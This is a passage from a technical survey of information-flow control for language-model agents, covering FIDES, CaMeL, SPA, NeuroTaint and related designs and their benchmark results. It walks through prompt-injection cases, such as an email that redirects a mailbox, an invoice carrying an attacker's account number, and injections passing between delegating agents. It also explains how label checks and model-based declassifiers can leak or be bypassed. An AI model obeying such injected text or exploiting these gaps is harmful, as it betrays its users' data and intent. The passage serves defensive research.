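One check better suited to a text bottleneck is to have a third model reword the explanation before the answerer receives it. This works like rounding a soft concept, because it disrupts codes that depend on exact wording or length but should preserve the stated reasons. Rewording will not remove an answer stated outright, and it cannot reveal why the explainer mentioned some facts and left out others. For example, an explainer might mention late payments only for loan applicants of a certain religion. A substitution test on religion could reveal this only if it included the explainer as well as the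 answerer.

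## Agents whose next step depends on restricted data

The explainer in a text bottleneck reads a question once and writes one explanation, but an agent works in a loop. It reads something, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step. If a user asks it to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager, it has to read text that strangers may have written. A prompt injection in one of those emails could make it send the mailbox to an attacker instead.

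The restricted input H is again the untrusted text, and L is the user's request and any trusted data. The outputs to protect are consequential actions, such as sending a message or making a payment. Full noninterference would prevent the agent from sending a summary of the untrusted text, so designers usually protect the choice of tools and some of the arguments, such as the recipient, and let the untrusted text affect the content of the message.

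A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. A result's labels combine the restrictions of all its inputs, so a text that combines a document Ana, Ben and Cleo may read with one Ben, Cleo and Dev may read can go only to Ben and Cleo.

### FIDES and the planner's label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft. Its planner asks a language model for the next step and passes on the tool call the model proposes. In the basic version, the planner adds every tool result to the conversation, and the conversation's label becomes restrictive enough to cover everything in it. Once an untrusted email enters, whatever the model writes next counts as untrusted too. Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels.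 One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted. Another allows information to go only to people who may read it.

With these rules alone, the agent can do little after it opens its first email. If a tool result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES therefore stores it in a variable and shows the planner's model only the variable's name. The model can still tell the software to send the contents of that variable to the manager. To get a summary, it calls a quarantined model, a second language model without tools, and the software stores the summary in another variable with the emails' labels. (An exact attention block could quarantine the emails in a similar way inside one model.) An injected command might ruin the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or add a tool call, because the planner's model never reads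 the command.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The planner can request a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model and read only that answer. The software enforces the format, so the answer carries at most one bit, however the attacker words the email. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text. This method declassifies information up to a known limit, and it also works when the answer is a choice from a fixed list of tasks.

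Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. They left out the restricted answer formats, which most of the tasks did not need. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agents completed these percentages of the tasks:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
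| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, protection lowers the basic planner's task completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks reaches 50%. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Others occur because the model handles variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the protected basic planner grew from 8 points to 16. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably narrow the gap between FIDES and the unprotected planner further.

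Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With checks, Costa and colleagues counted none against either, after inspecting the benchmark's verdicts by hand and excluding actions that the policy permits and attacks that only distort a text. This is good evidence that the policy held, but it does not mean that the untrusted text had no influence.

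### What the FIDES guarantee covers

The formal guarantee for secrets is a property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent, fix the sequence of steps it took, and write g for the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. The condition is:

if d and d′ have the same public part, then g(d) and g(d′) have the same public part.

Secret data therefore cannot flow into public data along that path. But this comparison keeps the path fixed, even though the agent chose the path after reading the data. The certification of exclusion for selectors has the same gap.

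Suppose an agent reads a confidential test result and sends a standard form to a clinic only if the result is positive. The form contains nothing secret, so explicit secrecy holds, yet the clinic learns the result when the form arrives. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the sequence of tool calls may learn from the agent's decisions. They argue that noninterference is too strict because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent reads a secret.

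FIDES is stricter with untrusted text. Its policy for consequential actions also checks the label on the decision to call the tool, which covers everything the model has read up to that point. If the planner reads an email and then decides to send a file, the decision counts as untrusted even when the file and the recipient come from the user.

### CaMeL and the urgent email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the plan before any untrusted data arrives. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a privileged model that reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, while a quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks every tool call against a policy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues,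 2026) states that under this design, untrusted data can affect which of the program's branches runs but cannot add a new one.

Suppose a user writes, "If the latest email is urgent, send the sales report to Dana." The program might be:

urgent := quarantined_model("Is this urgent?", email)
if urgent then send(report, Dana)

Let the policy require that everything the call to "send" depends on is trusted. The outcome depends on the interpreter's mode:

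| | Normal mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| What the call depends on | the report and the recipient | the report, the recipient and the email |
| If the email is urgent | Dana gets the report | the interpreter stops the call or asks the user |
| If it is not urgent | Dana gets nothing | Dana gets nothing |

Normal mode tracks only explicit flows, and both arguments come from the user, so the call passes. Strict mode treats everything inside a branch or loop as dependent on the value that controls the branch or loop, as a program-counter label does. *PolicySniff* (2026) reports that strict mode also covers cases where an error changes the agent's later actions.

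In normal mode, a stranger can cause the report to go out by writing an urgent email, but cannot choose a different file or recipient. The user asked for this rule, so strict mode can prevent the influence only by blocking the task or interrupting the user. That seems excessive for a report to a colleague but would be sensible for a payment, even though the program would have the same structure. Allowing the influence should therefore require a stated exception that the user or the developer approves.

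The example also applies to secrecy. If the email is confidential and Dana is an outsider, Dana learns in normal mode that the email was urgent because the report arrives. In strict mode, Dana receives no report whether or not the email was urgent.

### Errors, refusals and loop counts

A branch can set a variable instead of calling a tool. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, so it misses the leak in Fenton's example, where skipping an assignment reveals information. They also point out that untracked code outside the interpreter retries failed runs. Whether the policy stops a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal up to one bit, and those bits can accumulate across retries.

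Other events can carry information in the same way. If the quarantined model fails to find a detail and the program stops, the absence of later actions reveals the failure. If a loop sends one message per item, the number of messages reveals the number of items. Delays can also reveal information, though CaMeL's interpreter gives programs no access to a clock. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's exceptions and loose handling of types prevent strong guarantees about information flow, and recommends a dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

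Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a small language of this kind, with six types of step. Their software checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It analyses both arms of a branch under the condition's label, and the body of a loop under the label of the list it loops over. A variable set inside an arm disappears when the arm ends, so no later step can depend on whether the assignment happened. The check uses only the plan and the labels, so a refusal reveals nothing about an email's contents. In the example, SPA would reject the plan before opening the email if "send" required trusted inputs. However, a tool failure can still stop a run partway through, so how far the agent gets may depend on untrusted data.

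Garby and colleagues instead keep a general programming language and prove their probabilistic noninterference theorem for every program in it, including code that a model writes during the run. Such code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. The program stops if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation, much as under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule. CaMeL has no comparable theorem. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues' agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves CaMeL's completion rate. Attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that labels account for influence, because the policy determines which influence is allowed.

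Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one of which delegated work to the other two. The delegating agent received text from a database and correctly handled it as untrusted, but then included it in a written request to one of the other agents. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and planned from it. Label tracking had restarted at the boundary between the agents, as it can between a selector and a predictor. Under a mild assumption about what the agents can do, Peters-Gill and colleagues show that every such hierarchy with an untrusted data source has this weakness, even if each agent is secure by itself. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the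 two channels.

### Labelling an answer by the messages that mattered

If a model reads 20 trusted pages and one untrusted page, its answer counts as untrusted, even if the last page was irrelevant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the handling of labels in language models an open problem and says that, for now, an output has to carry the labels of all the inputs. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to drop some of them:

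1. Run the model on all the messages and record its answer y.
2. For each less restrictive label, keep only the messages at or below that label and measure how much less predictable y becomes.
3. Choose a label for which the loss is small, run the model again on the messages that remain, and return the new answer with that label.

They measure the loss by perplexity, and a label qualifies if

perplexity of y given the remaining messages − perplexity of y given all messages ≤ λ,

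where the developer chooses λ. Suppose a trusted page gives New York's population as 8.4 million, and an untrusted page gives it as about 8 million. The trusted page is enough to predict the answer "8.4 million", so the system answers again from that page alone and labels the result as trusted.

In a test with 14 documents per question, the method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of questions. On pairs of news articles, one trusted and one not, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered the label in 57% of cases where that was possible. In 23% of the cases where it lowered the label, it dropped a source the answer needed.

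Siddiqui and colleagues argue that such mistakes cannot make the labels unsafe. The final answer comes from a run that never received the excluded messages, so they cannot affect it, even if they contain a prompt injection. This is correct for a fixed choice of messages. But the system makes that choice by comparing answers, one of which came from all the messages. It is a selector that reads the whole input. With t for the trusted messages, u for the untrusted ones and M for the model, the system runs this program:

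if u hardly matters then return M(t) as trusted else return M(t, u) as untrusted

The condition depends on u, so the choice is an implicit flow. With only two labels, the leak is limited because every trusted answer is M(t), which does not depend on u. But u can still determine whether a trusted answer appears, and an attacker could use this to block an action that requires a trusted answer. The effect is more awkward when u is secret. Suppose an outsider asks whether a company plans a merger, and the public documents suggest that it does not. If a secret memo changes the answer, the answer becomes secret and the system withholds it, which reveals that a secret document affected the answer.

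With three labels, the content of an answer can leak as well. Suppose a public page says that an office will close in 2027, a staff memo says 2026, and secret board minutes confirm one of the two dates. If the minutes confirm 2027, the public page may be enough to predict the full answer, so the system answers from that page. If they confirm 2026, the system needs the memo too. An employee who may read the page and the memo, but not the minutes, could learn the confirmed date in either case. Siddiqui and colleagues' safety argument concerns what the final run receives, so it does not cover this leak.

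Developers could treat the choice as declassification, which limits the leak to log2 N bits per question when there are N possible labels. Measuring influence more accurately would not remove the leak. *GIF* proposes using its measure to determine when a flow is large enough to need a policy decision, but if the restricted passage can push the measure across the threshold, whether a decision is needed still depends on the passage.

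### Detecting a flow and preventing one

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for the influence of untrusted text after a run has ended, using the log of what the agent read and did. NeuroTaint first checks whether untrusted text reappears, even if reworded, in the arguments of a sensitive tool call. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint replaces the untrusted text in the log with a neutral placeholder and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model's answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an implicit flow.

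Cai and colleagues built 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks and compared NeuroTaint with a detector based on FIDES. Some of the results were:

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by the FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text influenced the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Influence passed between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| No influence | 140 | 1 | 94 |
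| No influence, but the topics overlapped | 14 | 14 | 9 |

NeuroTaint did much better on implicit flows, but it raised a false alarm in every scenario where the action only shared a topic with the untrusted text. Its test for implicit flows is also a substitution test, with a single substitute, and it uses a model to predict what the agent would have done rather than running the agent again.

The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES protects an agent. The FIDES baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, in harmful or harmless scenarios, which suggests that it did not work properly there. If the 40 implicit cases are spread evenly, eight of its 23 misses come from those frameworks. More importantly, the real FIDES planner doesn't need to detect influence. Once untrusted text has entered the conversation, the policy can refuse every consequential action, whether or not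 the text had any effect. This prevents influence that no detector would find, but it also means refusing many harmless actions. NeuroTaint doesn't refuse any actions, but it can help an investigator trace what went wrong after the agent has acted.

### Agents that keep files and memories

An agent that stores its results can carry untrusted text from one task to another. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent retrieves an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay that invoice. The attack works even if the invoice contains no command, because the plan is what the user wanted and only the account number is wrong.

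SPA stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later task retrieves it. The next planner reads only a description of the result, which an earlier planner wrote from trusted inputs before the tools ran. On a version of AgentDojo with linked tasks, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. However, the label checks lowered task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% on that version and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original benchmark. This is mainly because genuine invoices are untrusted too, so the check that stops the fraudulent payment also stops legitimate ones.

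Even the descriptions can carry a little information. SPA stores results only after a task succeeds, and an untrusted tool can make a task fail. The list of stored results that the next planner reads may therefore depend on what that tool did.

*Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell for agents that keeps one label on each file across commands and sessions. When a command finishes, its printed output and every file it created or changed get a label that covers everything the command received. By itself, this rule would miss the leak in Fenton's example, because a file that a command leaves unchanged keeps its old label.

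### Models as declassifiers

Strict labels block so much useful work that developers are tempted to let another model decide which text is harmless. Costa and colleagues note that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. *AgentArmor* (2025) instead asks a language model which inputs determined the agent's choice of tool and which determined the tool's parameters.

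A proof about the rest of the system still holds in such a design, but it covers less. Let c(H) be the text that the checker lets through, or a blank if it rejects the text. Correct label tracking can then guarantee at most delimited release of c(H), meaning that H affects the protected outputs only through c(H). If the checker accepts an injection by mistake, c(H) contains the whole injection, and the proof places no limit on its effects. An error rate that sounds low may not help much against an attacker who keeps trying. If a checker misses one attack in 100 and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through.

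Cai and colleagues provide some evidence on how often models err in this role. They asked several models to decide whether to block the flows that NeuroTaint had flagged. GPT-4.1 mini let through 61 of the 187 genuine flows, and Claude Opus 4.6 let through 8. They counted every genuine flow as one that should be blocked, so some of the decisions to let flows through may have been reasonable.

Designers can contain the damage from such errors. In Garby and colleagues' programming language, a program can relabel data only with an explicit instruction, which an auditor can find in the code. They prove that relabelling data as trusted leaves the guarantee for secrets intact, so a checker that wrongly accepts an email cannot make a confidential file public by doing so.

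The restricted answer formats in FIDES limit each yes-or-no answer to one bit, even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model. But one bit could be enough to approve a payment, and 20 such answers are enough to pick one option out of a million, so the policy also has to limit how many answers the planner may read.
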